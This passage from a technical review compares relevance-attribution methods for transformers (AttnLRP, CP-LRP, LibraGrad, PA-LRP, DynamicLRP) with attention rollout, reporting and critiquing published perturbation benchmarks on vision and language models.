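Adding the same constant to every matching score leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevances the rule assigns to the scores. In the example, adding 1 to both scores keeps their total relevance at 0.29 but changes the separate values from 0.29 and 0 to about 1.01 and −0.72. A network could produce this shift by adding the same vector to every key, so two models with identical attention can get different relevances for their matching scores.

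### Gated layers and mixtures of experts

Many newer language models contain further products outside attention. The feed-forward layers of LLaMA 2 compute

SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x

where SiLU is an activation function similar to GELU. One branch acts as a gate on the other. If an entry of the gate is 0.5 and the matching entry of the other branch is 4, their product is 2. With a relevance of 2, AttnLRP gives 1 to each branch, passes the gate's share through SiLU unchanged, and applies the ε-rule to W₁ and W₂.

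A mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral 8x7B has several feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer. A small router scores the experts for each token and keeps the k highest, and the layer adds up their outputs:

Σᵢ softmax(TopK(W_g x))ᵢ · FFNᵢ(x)

A mixture-of-experts layer has the same form as attention, with experts in place of tokens. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between each expert's output and its routing weight, then passes the weight's share through the softmax rule to the router. Experts that weren't selected don't appear in the sum, so neither they nor their scores get any relevance. The heatmap therefore can't show how close a different expert came to being selected.

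Ali and colleagues had not discussed either type of layer, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP for their comparison by holding the gates and routing weights constant as well.

### AttnLRP against CP-LRP on language models

The tests on LLaMA 2-7B remove tokens by setting their embedding vectors to zero, once from least to most relevant and once from most to least. The score is the area between the two curves of the model's logit, and higher is better. The two tasks are classifying IMDB film reviews and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, with 4,000 samples for each.

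Mixtral and the encoder-decoder model Flan-T5-XL answered questions from SQuAD v2, a dataset that marks where the answer appears in a text. Here the measure is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token lies inside the marked answer. Achtibat and colleagues used only questions that the models answered correctly. They concede that a model may also rely on words outside the answer.

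Starting from CP-LRP in every layer, they replaced its rules with those of AttnLRP one type of layer at a time:

| Rules | LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Also in gated feed-forward layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
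| Also in routing layers | – | – | 0.96 | – |

The last number in each column is for the full AttnLRP method. In the main comparison, CP-LRP scores 0.91 on Flan-T5-XL, not 0.90. The improvements on LLaMA are far larger than the standard errors, which are about 0.05 on IMDB and 0.13 on Wikipedia. On Mixtral, AttnLRP's top token was almost always in the answer, compared with only half the time for CP-LRP.

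Achtibat and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of nonlinear operations in each model. Flan-T5-XL has standard attention and plain feed-forward layers, and AttnLRP hardly improves on CP-LRP for this model. LLaMA 2 adds gates, and Mixtral adds gates and routing.

The comparison between models is weak evidence for this. CP-LRP already scored 0.91 on Flan-T5-XL, which left little room for improvement, and the LLaMA scores use a different measure. The steps within each model are more convincing because every replacement improved the result. On Mixtral, the gates and the router together account for 0.26 of the 0.46 gain, more than the attention rules do.

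The gains from gates and routing may depend on the attention layers below them. Both branches of a gated layer read the same token's vector, so dividing relevance between them can't move any to another token within that layer. It can change which entries of the vector hold the relevance, and the attention layers below may then send it to different tokens.

The ablation can't show whether the softmax rule helps, because the attention step introduces it together with the equal split, and either could be responsible for the gain. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) splits relevance equally at gates but holds the attention weights constant, a combination that would be useful to test here, although *RelP* uses it to find the internal components behind a behaviour, not to make heatmaps. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026)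 adopts AttnLRP's rules for transformers, so researchers still use both approaches to attention.

Arras and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Achtibat and colleagues, also ran AttnLRP on their subject-verb sentences. The scores again show how often the subject ranked in the top two:

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| BERT (large) | 0.560 | 0.641 |
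| GPT-2 (small) | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 (XL) | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.747 | 0.885 |

The large gains on Llama, which has gated layers, fit the explanation from nonlinear operations. The results on BERT and GPT-2 don't, because AttnLRP does better on BERT and worse on GPT-2 even though neither model has gates or routing. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families with similar components.

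## What more is needed for image noise, token positions and new layer types?

On images, the choice of rule for ordinary linear layers matters much more than the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues found that the ε-rule, which works well on language models, gives noisy maps on ViTs. The basic rules also don't account for the relevance of a token's position, and nobody has written rules for some layer types.

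### Why image heatmaps are noisy

Achtibat and colleagues attribute the noise to gradient shattering. In a network with many layers, the gradient can differ greatly between two almost identical inputs, even when the output hardly changes. The function x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) has the same problem in one dimension. Its ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, but the slope swings between −9 and 11. Gradient × Input uses this local slope, so its scores can swing too. The ε-rule is close enough to Gradient × Input to have the same problem.

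Language models showed no visible noise. Achtibat and colleagues hypothesize that this has to do with text being made of discrete tokens.

Their remedy is the γ-rule, an older LRP rule that gives extra weight to the contributions that agree with the sign of a neuron's total. If the total zⱼ is positive, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

If the total is negative, the rule boosts the negative contributions instead. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4 to a neuron that has a relevance of 1:

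| γ | Score of the first input | Score of the second input | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ε-rule with negligible ε) | 5 | −4 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 2.78 | −1.78 | 4.56 |
| 1 | 1.67 | −0.67 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 1.08 | −0.08 | 1.16 |
| ∞ (positive-only rule) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scores always add up to 1, but a larger γ limits how large the positive and negative scores that cancel can get. It also makes the scores less sensitive to small changes in the contributions. If the second contribution changes from −4 to −4.5 and the neuron's relevance stays at 1, the ε-rule's scores roughly double to 10 and −9. With γ = 1, they only move to 1.82 and −0.82. The drawback is that evidence against the class fades from the map as γ grows.

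### How much the γ-rule helps

Achtibat and colleagues tested the rule on ViT-B-16 with 3,200 ImageNet pictures. They scored each method by the area between the two perturbation curves, as in their tests on LLaMA 2. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule, and AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the γ-rule.

Changing the rule for linear layers therefore added 3.53 points, while switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP added only 0.13, which also includes the effect of AttnLRP's equal split for products. In this test, the linear-layer rule mattered far more than the softmax rule. Achtibat and colleagues call the gap between CP-LRP and AttnLRP minimal on larger ViTs too. When speed matters, they recommend blocking relevance at the softmax in ViTs, as CP-LRP does, because the softmax adds to the shattering.

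The comparison has no AttnLRP result with the ε-rule, so it doesn't show whether AttnLRP depends on the γ-rule as much as CP-LRP does. It also doesn't test the rule separately on the convolution that turns pixels into patch vectors and on the linear layers outside attention. The best γ can differ greatly between them. To make their own software behave like AttnLRP on a ViT, Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, used γ = 130 for the convolution and γ = 0.001 for the linear layers. With these values, the convolution nearly follows the positive-only rule and the linear layers nearly follow the ε-rule. If the values are typical, much of the γ-rule's benefit may come from the convolution alone.

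Achtibat and colleagues list the need to tune γ to the model and the dataset as one of the method's limitations. Tuning γ on a perturbation test may produce a map that suits that test's way of masking pixels. CP-LRP with the ε-rule has no comparable setting to tune, so part of the gap between 2.53 and 6.06 may come from tuning γ.

### Corrected gradients, summed over layers

LibraGrad, the method of Mehri and colleagues, addresses poor ViT heatmaps without a γ. It starts from the condition that the Gradient × Input scores of all inputs and biases should add up to the output. Older convolutional networks meet this condition because they behave like a linear function plus a constant near any given input, but transformers don't because they multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input.

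LibraGrad restores the condition by holding the attention weights, the normalisation's denominator and the gate inside an activation function constant. In gated feed-forward layers, it halves the gradient on each branch, as AttnLRP does. Any gradient-based heatmap method can then use the corrected gradients.

The choice of heatmap method turns out to matter a great deal. FullGrad+ computes Gradient × Input at the input of every layer, not just at the image, and adds up all these maps together with the scores of the biases. The table compares it with Gradient × Input for ViT-B on the ImageNet deletion test from earlier, where higher scores are better:

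| | Ordinary gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input at the image | 34.4 | 38.6 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 |

The correction adds 4.2 points at the image but 18.9 points when the method sums over layers. Noise that differs from layer to layer may partly average out in the sum, although the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Across seven other models, most of them large, correcting the gradients raised FullGrad+'s average score from 40.6 to 64.2, while AttnLRP averaged 44.9. The main comparison doesn't include a separate version of AttnLRP or CP-LRP with the γ-rule, so it can't show whether summing over layers works better than the γ-rule.

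Removing one correction at a time on a smaller model, EVA2-S, gave these results for FullGrad+:

| Version | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| All corrections | 71.7 |
| Without the activation rule | 71.6 |
| Without the gate rule | 67.0 |
| Without the attention rule | 65.2 |
| Without the normalisation rule | 49.9 |
| Without the attention and normalisation rules | 61.2 |
| Ordinary gradients | 48.0 |

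The normalisation rule is again the most important. Without it, the attention rule lowers the score from 61.2 to 49.9. Ali and colleagues saw a much smaller drop of this kind on IMDB. The activation rule makes almost no difference here, which weakens the idea that its absence explains CP-LRP's poor results on images.

FullGrad+ counts the same evidence again at every layer, so its scores no longer add up to the logit, even though that sum was the reason for the correction. FullGrad counts the image and the biases only once each, and Mehri and colleagues report an error of 0.0 for it. FullGrad+ also assigns a hidden vector's score to the patch at that position, even though attention has already mixed in information from other patches.

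Mehri and colleagues call the improvement universal, but their tables contain exceptions. For example, on DeiT3, another ViT, corrected gradients lowered a Grad-CAM variant's agreement with object outlines from 60.3 to 46.7. They tested only image models, so it is still unknown whether summing corrected gradients over layers helps in language models.

### Relevance for a token's position

Attention by itself does not account for token order. Shuffling the tokens doesn't change what each one receives from the others, so transformers need separate information about position. Some add a position vector, either learned or made of fixed sine and cosine values, to each token's vector at the input. Llama models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer by angles proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends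 on how far apart the two tokens are.

In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore the relevance of positions. Their method, PA-LRP, treats the input as token-position pairs. Each token i has a content vector Eᵢ and a position term Pᵢₖ for every layer k where position enters. Each position term keeps the relevance that reaches it.

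For learned position vectors, the ε-rule for addition is enough:

R(Pᵢ) = Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Eᵢ + ε) · R(zᵢ)

where zᵢ = Pᵢ + Eᵢ is the vector that enters the first layer. If one entry has a content value of 3, a position value of 1 and a relevance of 4, the content gets 3 and the position gets 1. A map that reads only the content loses the 1. Bakish and colleagues measured this loss on three sizes of DeiT, an image model with learned positions. Positions held 16.75% of the relevance in the tiny model, 22.39% in the small one and 9.22% in the base one. The same formula covers sine and cosine encodings, with the fixed values in place of the learned ones.

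This loss is easy to avoid by reading the heatmap at zᵢ, before the split. Both parts of zᵢ belong to the same patch, so the heatmap already includes the position's share.

Rotary encoding needs a different rule because it multiplies. PA-LRP first uses AttnLRP to find the relevance of the rotated queries Q̃ and keys K̃, then assigns half of each to the rotation:

R(rotation at token i) = ½R(Q̃ᵢ) + ½R(K̃ᵢ)

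In the earlier head that read 5 and −1, AttnLRP gave about 0.15 to the query and 0.15 to the first token's key. If that head used rotary encoding, PA-LRP would leave about 0.07 at each of the two positions and pass the other 0.07 on to each token's content. AttnLRP treats the rotation as a fixed linear step, so it passes on the full 0.15. AttnLRP loses no relevance this way, but the relevance it passes on can move to other tokens in the layers below, while PA-LRP keeps half of it at the positions where the rotation was applied. The rotary rule needs relevance to reach the queries and keys, so it can't work with CP-LRP.

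### What PA-LRP gains

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP and with a map made from the position terms alone. One of their tests restores tokens in order of relevance and measures the squared error of the model's output, so lower is better:

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions alone | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
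| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next word | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

PA-LRP lowers the error by 14.5% on LLaMA 2-7B. On LLaMA 3-8B, which had no fine-tuning for the task, it lowers the error by 7.7% on multiple-choice questions and by 3% on next-word prediction. On Tiny-LLaMA, the full method improves by 39%. The paper's text gives 51%, but that figure is for positions alone.

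The gains on images are more mixed. Agreement with object outlines rose by 1.3 to 3.1 points of mIoU on all three sizes of DeiT. Results on the negative perturbation test also improved, but PA-LRP did worse than AttnLRP in half of the positive tests.

Surprisingly, a map of positions alone can match or beat AttnLRP. Bakish and colleagues conclude that position carries a large part of the signal. Their pictures for DeiT somewhat support this, since the position maps cover whole animals while AttnLRP highlights scattered patches.

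For the Llama models, the name "position" may be misleading. The rotary rule always gives the rotation half of the relevance, even for a token at position zero, where the rotation angle is zero and the query is unchanged. Summed over the layers, the position terms therefore measure how much relevance passed through each token's queries and keys. Collecting scores at every layer, as FullGrad+ does, may contribute as much to their success as position does. A useful control would collect the relevance of queries and keys at every layer without splitting off the rotation, but the paper's ablations don't include one.

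For each token, PA-LRP sums only the positive entries of the content and position terms, so entries of 3 and −3 count as 3 instead of 0. The final map therefore shows no negative evidence and doesn't add up to the logit, although Bakish and colleagues prove conservation for the scores before this step. When they removed the separate position terms for each layer on LLaMA 2-7B, the method did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures.

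### Position rules that the tests don't cover

Bakish and colleagues also give a rule for ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts the matching score between tokens i and j by an amount proportional to their distance, i − j. They divide the relevance of this adjustment between the two position numbers. For neighbouring tokens at positions 100 and 99, with a relevance of 1 to share, the proportional rule gives 100 and −99. The printed formula omits the minus sign, so the scores add up to 199 instead of 1. Even with the sign restored, the scores depend on where the numbering starts. If the same tokens are numbered 2 and 1, their scores are 2 and −1, although ALiBi's effect depends only on the distance between them.

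None of the models in their experiments uses ALiBi or sine and cosine encodings. The experiments also don't include a task that depends mainly on word order, where a map that includes position should have its clearest advantage.

They construct a small theoretical example in which only position matters and earlier LRP rules give every token a score of zero. But the example leaves out the softmax and gives both tokens the same value vector. With a softmax, the weights would add to one and the output would equal that shared vector regardless of position, so scores of zero for the positions would be correct.

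### Rules for operations instead of layers

LRP software usually attaches its rules to a model's modules (building blocks such as linear or attention layers), so a new kind of module needs new code. A rule can easily be missed, as Nishankar and colleagues found with unrecognised normalisation layers. AttnLRP's software supports specific model families, and according to Lee and Millan Arias, each needs its own adapted copy of the model.

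DynamicLRP instead works on the computation graph, the record PyTorch keeps of every elementary operation in a forward pass, such as adding, multiplying matrices or reshaping an array. Backpropagation works for any model because PyTorch has a derivative rule for each operation. DynamicLRP takes the same approach to relevance, with rules for 47 operations.

The graph doesn't always hold the numbers that LRP needs, however. To divide the relevance of a + b, one has to know a and b, but the derivative of a sum is 1 for both, so PyTorch doesn't store them at the addition. DynamicLRP handles this with a placeholder called a promise. Suppose a is a matrix product that the model then reshaped:

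1. At the addition, DynamicLRP creates a promise and sends one branch of it towards a and another towards b.
2. On the way to a, it reaches the reshaping, which stores no values either. The branch records this step and moves on.
3. At the matrix product, it finds stored inputs. It recomputes the product, repeats the reshaping and so recovers a.
4. Once it has recovered b in the same way, it divides the relevance and sends each share down through the recorded steps.

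Skip connections can make two branches wait for each other. DynamicLRP then lets the search for missing values run ahead of the normal order.

Lee and Millan Arias describe a rule for addition that splits relevance among the added terms in proportion to their absolute values. This keeps the scores from exploding, but it counts negative contributions as support for the result, a drawback that Bach and colleagues had pointed out.

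### Coverage is easier to show than faithfulness

Lee and Millan Arias checked their rules against the graphs of 15 models:

| Type | Models |
|---|---|
| Vision | VGG16, ResNet-50, ViT-B-16, EfficientNetV2, SigLIP 2 |
| Language | GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Flan-T5 |
| Audio | Wav2Vec2, Whisper |
| Charts to text | DePlot |
| State-space model | Mamba |

The rules covered 99.92% of the operations without model-specific code. Of the 25 operations they did not cover, 24 were in Mamba, which processes sequences without attention.

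Having a rule for each operation doesn't guarantee a good rule for the whole layer. For example, some models write RMSNorm as multiplication by 1 divided by the root mean square. A program that treats this as an ordinary product and splits the relevance equally gives half to the normalising factor, whereas CP-LRP and AttnLRP give it none. In Mehri and colleagues' ablation, a wrong rule did the most damage in the normalisation layer.

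Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on only four of the models. On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between perturbation curves. For this run, they skipped the softmax and chose the γ values by hand to imitate AttnLRP. The result shows that their software can reproduce a known set of rules, but someone still had to choose the rules for the model. On VGG16, a convolutional network, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an existing LRP library. (The paper's text and its tables disagree about which image dataset went with which model.)

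Lee and Millan Arias tested RoBERTa and Flan-T5 on questions from SQuAD v2. The token with the highest relevance was inside the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa and 98.6% for Flan-T5. These models answer by choosing the start and end of a passage, so each token has its own score as a possible start or end. A skip connection leads straight from each token to its score, so relevance can easily reach the answer tokens. Lee and Millan Arias ran no other attribution method on these two models for comparison.

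Hand-written rules are scarcest for the kinds of model that include Mamba, Whisper and DePlot. DynamicLRP can produce relevance scores for nearly all of these three models' operations, but the paper reports only this coverage for them and has no perturbation test of the resulting maps.

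## Are these maps more faithful than rollout?

Maps that use gradients or LRP are usually more faithful than attention rollout. In most published tests, they better predict how a model responds when parts of its input are removed. But their lead varies from about one percentage point to a complete reversal of the ranking, and rollout does better in a few comparisons. The studies also differ in what they remove, what they replace it with and which outputs they measure, so one can compare methods within a study but not scores between studies.

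### Image classifiers

In 2020, Chefer and colleagues tested hybrid rollout against plain rollout and four other methods on ViT-Base. They ran perturbation tests on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and measured overlap with object outlines (mIoU) on a smaller set.

| Method | Positive test (lower is better) | Negative test (higher is better) | mIoU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
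| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| LRP carried to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| LRP read at the last attention map | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Hybrid rollout | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

Hybrid rollout led on all three measures, but only by 3.0 points over rollout in the positive test and 1.1 in the negative. The lead grows slightly when the map is made for the true class instead of the predicted one, because hybrid rollout improves to 16.04 in the positive test and 55.04 in the negative, while rollout's map can't change. Using gradients or relevance alone didn't guarantee a better map, since rollout clearly beat both Grad-CAM and LRP carried to the pixels.

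The 6.5-point lead in mIoU depends partly on using each map's own average as the cut-off for what counts as highlighted. Mean average precision, which needs no cut-off, differed by only 1.3 points between the two rollouts (84.76 and 86.03).

Achtibat and colleagues found much larger differences in 2024 on a similar model, ViT-B-16. Their score is the area between the two perturbation curves, so a random map scores about zero. Rollout scored 1.31, gradient-weighted rollout (GAE) 2.60 and AttnLRP 6.19, with standard errors of about 0.03. Part of the wider spread may come from measuring the logit instead of accuracy, because the logit can keep falling after the model has switched to the wrong class, when accuracy on that picture can't fall any further.

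AttnLRP even beat KernelSHAP, which scored 4.71. One might expect KernelSHAP to do well in a masking test because it estimates the effect of each part of the image by running the model on many partly masked copies. But the LRP methods' large lead depends on the γ-rule. With the ε-rule, CP-LRP scored 2.53, slightly less than GAE.

The ranking can also change with model size. Jo and colleagues compared their own method, DAP, with several others on four sizes of ViT. They used 800 images from ImageNet's training set, which the models had probably seen before. Each cell below gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better). LeGrad takes gradients with respect to the attention maps and combines them across layers without a rollout.

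| Model | Rollout | Hybrid rollout | DAP | Grad-CAM | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 0.187 / 0.533 | 0.162 / 0.542 | 0.200 / 0.510 | 0.211 / 0.494 | 0.165 / 0.550 |
| ViT-S | 0.327 / 0.583 | 0.243 / 0.643 | 0.209 / 0.696 | 0.205 / 0.689 | 0.199 / 0.693 |
| ViT-B | 0.397 / 0.654 | 0.309 / 0.703 | 0.249 / 0.755 | 0.248 / 0.748 | 0.242 / 0.754 |
| ViT-L | 0.564 / 0.694 | 0.609 / 0.632 | 0.398 / 0.798 | 0.383 / 0.795 | 0.343 / 0.805 |

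Hybrid rollout beats plain rollout on the three smaller models but loses on ViT-L. Achtibat and colleagues had excluded hybrid rollout from their comparison because it was numerically unstable in preliminary runs. The same instability could explain the loss on ViT-L, since errors can accumulate over twice as many layers as in ViT-B, but this is only a guess.

DAP, by contrast, is much better than rollout on the larger models but worse on ViT-T. Jo and colleagues suggest that attention is less reliable in such a small model. Grad-CAM, which supplies DAP's priors, does even worse on ViT-T, so DAP's poor result there may come from the priors.

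LeGrad beats plain rollout on all four models and clearly beats hybrid rollout on the three larger ones. The first-order argument for gradient-weighted attention doesn't justify multiplying the layers together, and these results suggest that a good map doesn't require it. However, LeGrad and hybrid rollout also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication.

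Grad-CAM's scores are the most puzzling. It did much worse than rollout in the 2020 table and again in 2024 (0.27 against 1.31), but here it does much better than rollout on three of the four models. There are several ways to apply Grad-CAM to a ViT. The two earlier studies weighted the last attention map by its gradient, and a version that uses another layer or other activations can behave differently. The models and images also differ between studies. We can therefore infer little about one study's Grad-CAM from another study's result.

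### Text classifiers

In 2022, Ali and colleagues compared rollout, GAE and CP-LRP on nine datasets, mostly of short texts. Lior Wolf, who co-invented GAE, was a co-author, which makes it less likely that they ran GAE badly. The table shows results from their activation test (highest scores restored first) and pruning test (smallest absolute scores removed first) for three of these datasets.

| Dataset and test | Random | Last-layer attention | Rollout | GAE | CP-LRP |
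|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, activation (higher is better) | 0.664 | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| SST-2, pruning (lower is better) | 3.97 | 2.56 | 2.43 | 2.26 | 1.56 |
| IMDB, activation | 0.673 | 0.708 | 0.738 | 0.872 | 0.939 |
| IMDB, pruning | 2.16 | 1.65 | 1.04 | 1.63 | 0.65 |
| MNIST, activation | 0.324 | 0.862 | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.948 |
| MNIST, pruning | 69.82 | 45.82 | 115.2 | 59.81 | 17.49 |

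CP-LRP beat both other methods on all nine datasets and in both tests. GAE beat rollout in every activation test. On SST-2, rollout's score was closer to random than to GAE's, and no better than that of the last layer's attention weights.

Part of CP-LRP's lead in the activation test probably comes from its negative scores. For example, a review might call the acting superb and the plot dull, and the model might classify it as positive. CP-LRP can rank "dull" last because the word counts against that classification, so the test restores it last. With rollout's ranking, the test will restore "dull" early if the model attends to it.

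In the pruning test, however, rollout beat GAE on IMDB (1.04 against 1.63), on tweets labelled for hate speech (6.55 against 7.40) and, narrowly, on one set of dialogues (1.53 against 1.56). Clamping is a likely reason. Pruning measures how far the logits move in either direction, so a good map should keep a token that provides strong negative evidence until late. GAE gives such a token a score near zero and removes it early, while rollout keeps it if the model attends to it. CP-LRP avoids this problem because the test sorts its scores by absolute size.

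The strangest results are on MNIST, where the unprocessed attention weights of the Graphormer's last layer beat both rollout and GAE by a wide margin. In the pruning test, rollout did much worse than a random order. Ali and colleagues observe that the attention-based maps put too much relevance on the background and too little on the digit. Combining the layers seems to have destroyed a useful signal, since the last layer's weights did well in the activation test.

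### Models that generate text

The gap is widest on decoders. The table gives Achtibat and colleagues' 2024 language results. For LLaMA 2-7B, the scores are areas between curves, and for the other two models they are the share of top tokens inside the marked answer. The number in brackets is the overlap (intersection over union) between that answer and all tokens with a positive score.

| Method | LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
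|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) |
| GAE | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

On Wikipedia, rollout did far worse than chance, even though Achtibat and colleagues had tuned the rollout methods on part of the data. Its score of −3.49 means that removing the tokens rollout ranked lowest hurt the model's prediction more than removing those it ranked highest. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout is biased towards the start of the text in decoders. That bias would produce this result if the next word depends mainly on recent ones.

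Weighting the attention by gradients fixes nearly all of this. GAE comes close to AttnLRP on Wikipedia and in finding the answer, and the two tie on Flan-T5-XL. GAE also beats CP-LRP on Wikipedia and on Mixtral. Ali and colleagues had found CP-LRP ahead on every dataset, but their models had neither gated layers nor routing, which cause much of CP-LRP's deficit here.

GAE scores poorly on overlap with the marked answers, which Achtibat and colleagues attribute to background noise. The measure heavily penalizes maps without negative scores. If three tokens of a 100-token passage form the answer and every token has a positive score, however small, the overlap is 0.03, even when the answer's tokens score a thousand times higher than the rest. A reader of a coloured heatmap would hardly notice such noise. GAE's low overlap therefore shows that its maps aren't sparse, but it is weak evidence of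 whether they rank tokens correctly.

### Subject–verb agreement and ALTI-Logit

Arras and colleagues left rollout out of their 2025 benchmark because earlier studies had found it inferior. Their results are still relevant to rollout because the benchmark includes ALTI-Logit, which multiplies matrices across layers much as rollout does.

ALTI-Logit uses the skip connections, through which each attention and feed-forward layer adds a vector to the final token's representation. The dot product of that vector with the output vector for the predicted word is the layer's contribution to the word's logit. The method splits an attention layer's contribution among the tokens it read from, treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in the normalisation as constants. To trace those tokens back to the input, it builds a matrix for each layer from the sizes of the actual contributions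 and multiplies the matrices together. It doesn't trace a feed-forward layer's contribution back to the input tokens.

The measure below is the mean reciprocal rank of the subject. A sentence counts as 1 if the subject is the highest-scoring token, ½ if it is the second highest, and so on. "Gradient" is the size of the gradient at each token, not multiplied by the input.

| Model | Random | Gradient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
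|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 0.149 | 0.718 | 0.637 | 0.705 | – |
| BERT (large) | 0.149 | 0.551 | 0.521 | 0.580 | – |
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.360 | 0.551 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.808 |
| GPT-2 (XL) | 0.360 | 0.546 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.326 | 0.366 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.623 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.326 | 0.311 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.557 |

ALTI-Logit performs best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP performs best on Llama, both by a wide margin. The plain gradient is about as good as AttnLRP on BERT, to which Arras and colleagues did not adapt ALTI-Logit, but it is hardly better than chance on Llama. ALTI-Logit's success on GPT-2 also suggests that multiplying matrices across layers is not rollout's main fault in language models, which may instead be that its matrices contain only attention weights.

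On Llama, ALTI-Logit gives a high score to the start-of-text marker, as CP-LRP did in the Everest example. Both methods hold the attention weights constant. Because many heads attend strongly to that marker, such methods may well overrate it.

Two of the five people behind this benchmark, Lapuschkin and Samek, had also worked on AttnLRP. AttnLRP's loss on GPT-2 is therefore more convincing than its win on Llama, although the sentences and code are public, so others can check both results.

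The decision to skip rollout is less convincing. They rely partly on the 2023 study in which Ferrando and colleagues introduced ALTI-Logit. Ferrando and colleagues labeled the first subject in a sentence as the correct answer, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. With the labels corrected, ALTI-Logit scores 0.81 on GPT-2 small instead of about 0.60. An error of that size could have changed other methods' scores too, so a rerun with rollout would have been useful.

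### The case for rollout

Jia and colleagues propose a "native-readout hypothesis", which gives a reason to expect rollout to do well. They hypothesize that a method's faithfulness under a given test depends on how close the method is to the operations the model uses to reach its decision. By that standard, rollout's attention matrices are closer to those operations than Grad-CAM's gradients are.

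They tested this on wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon wafer have failed. The classifier has to recognise nine kinds of pattern, such as a ring or a scratch. They paired a small ViT with rollout and three other models with Grad-CAM. One of these three, Swin-Tiny, is also a transformer, but rollout doesn't apply to it because its attention works within local windows and it has no [CLS] token. All scores in the table are deletion scores, where lower is better, from one training run per model.

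| Model and its own method | Own method, removed pixels set to zero | Own method, removed pixels blurred | RISE, removed pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

With removed pixels set to zero, rollout has half the deletion score of any Grad-CAM map, and it was also ahead in all three training runs. But the model changes along with the method in each row. The ViT is the least accurate of the four models, and a less confident model tends to get a lower deletion score with any map. The ViT also did better on insertion (0.693 against at most 0.534 over the three runs), where low confidence would work against it, so low confidence can't be the whole explanation.

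RISE separates the two influences. It runs the model on 4,000 randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the model's confidence in the class. With RISE, the four models score about the same, so the gap came mostly from the explanation methods. On the same ViT, RISE scores 0.093 against rollout's 0.221, without using the model's internals. Jia and colleagues accept this. They call their hypothesis a principle of compatibility and don't promise that the closest method is the best.

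Their audit is therefore a reason to check Grad-CAM before using it on any model, but it doesn't show that rollout beats GAE or LRP on a ViT. They chose rollout over Chefer and colleagues' class-specific method because rollout stays closest to the attention matrices, which made it the cleanest test of their idea.

### What removal does to the input

Masked inputs are unlike the training data, so the model's output can fall because evidence is missing or because the replacement is unusual. Elsewhere in their paper, Ali and colleagues warn against studying bias with artificial template sentences, because such inputs may lie outside the training distribution and cause unstable predictions. Yet their activation test begins with a sentence made entirely of unknown words.

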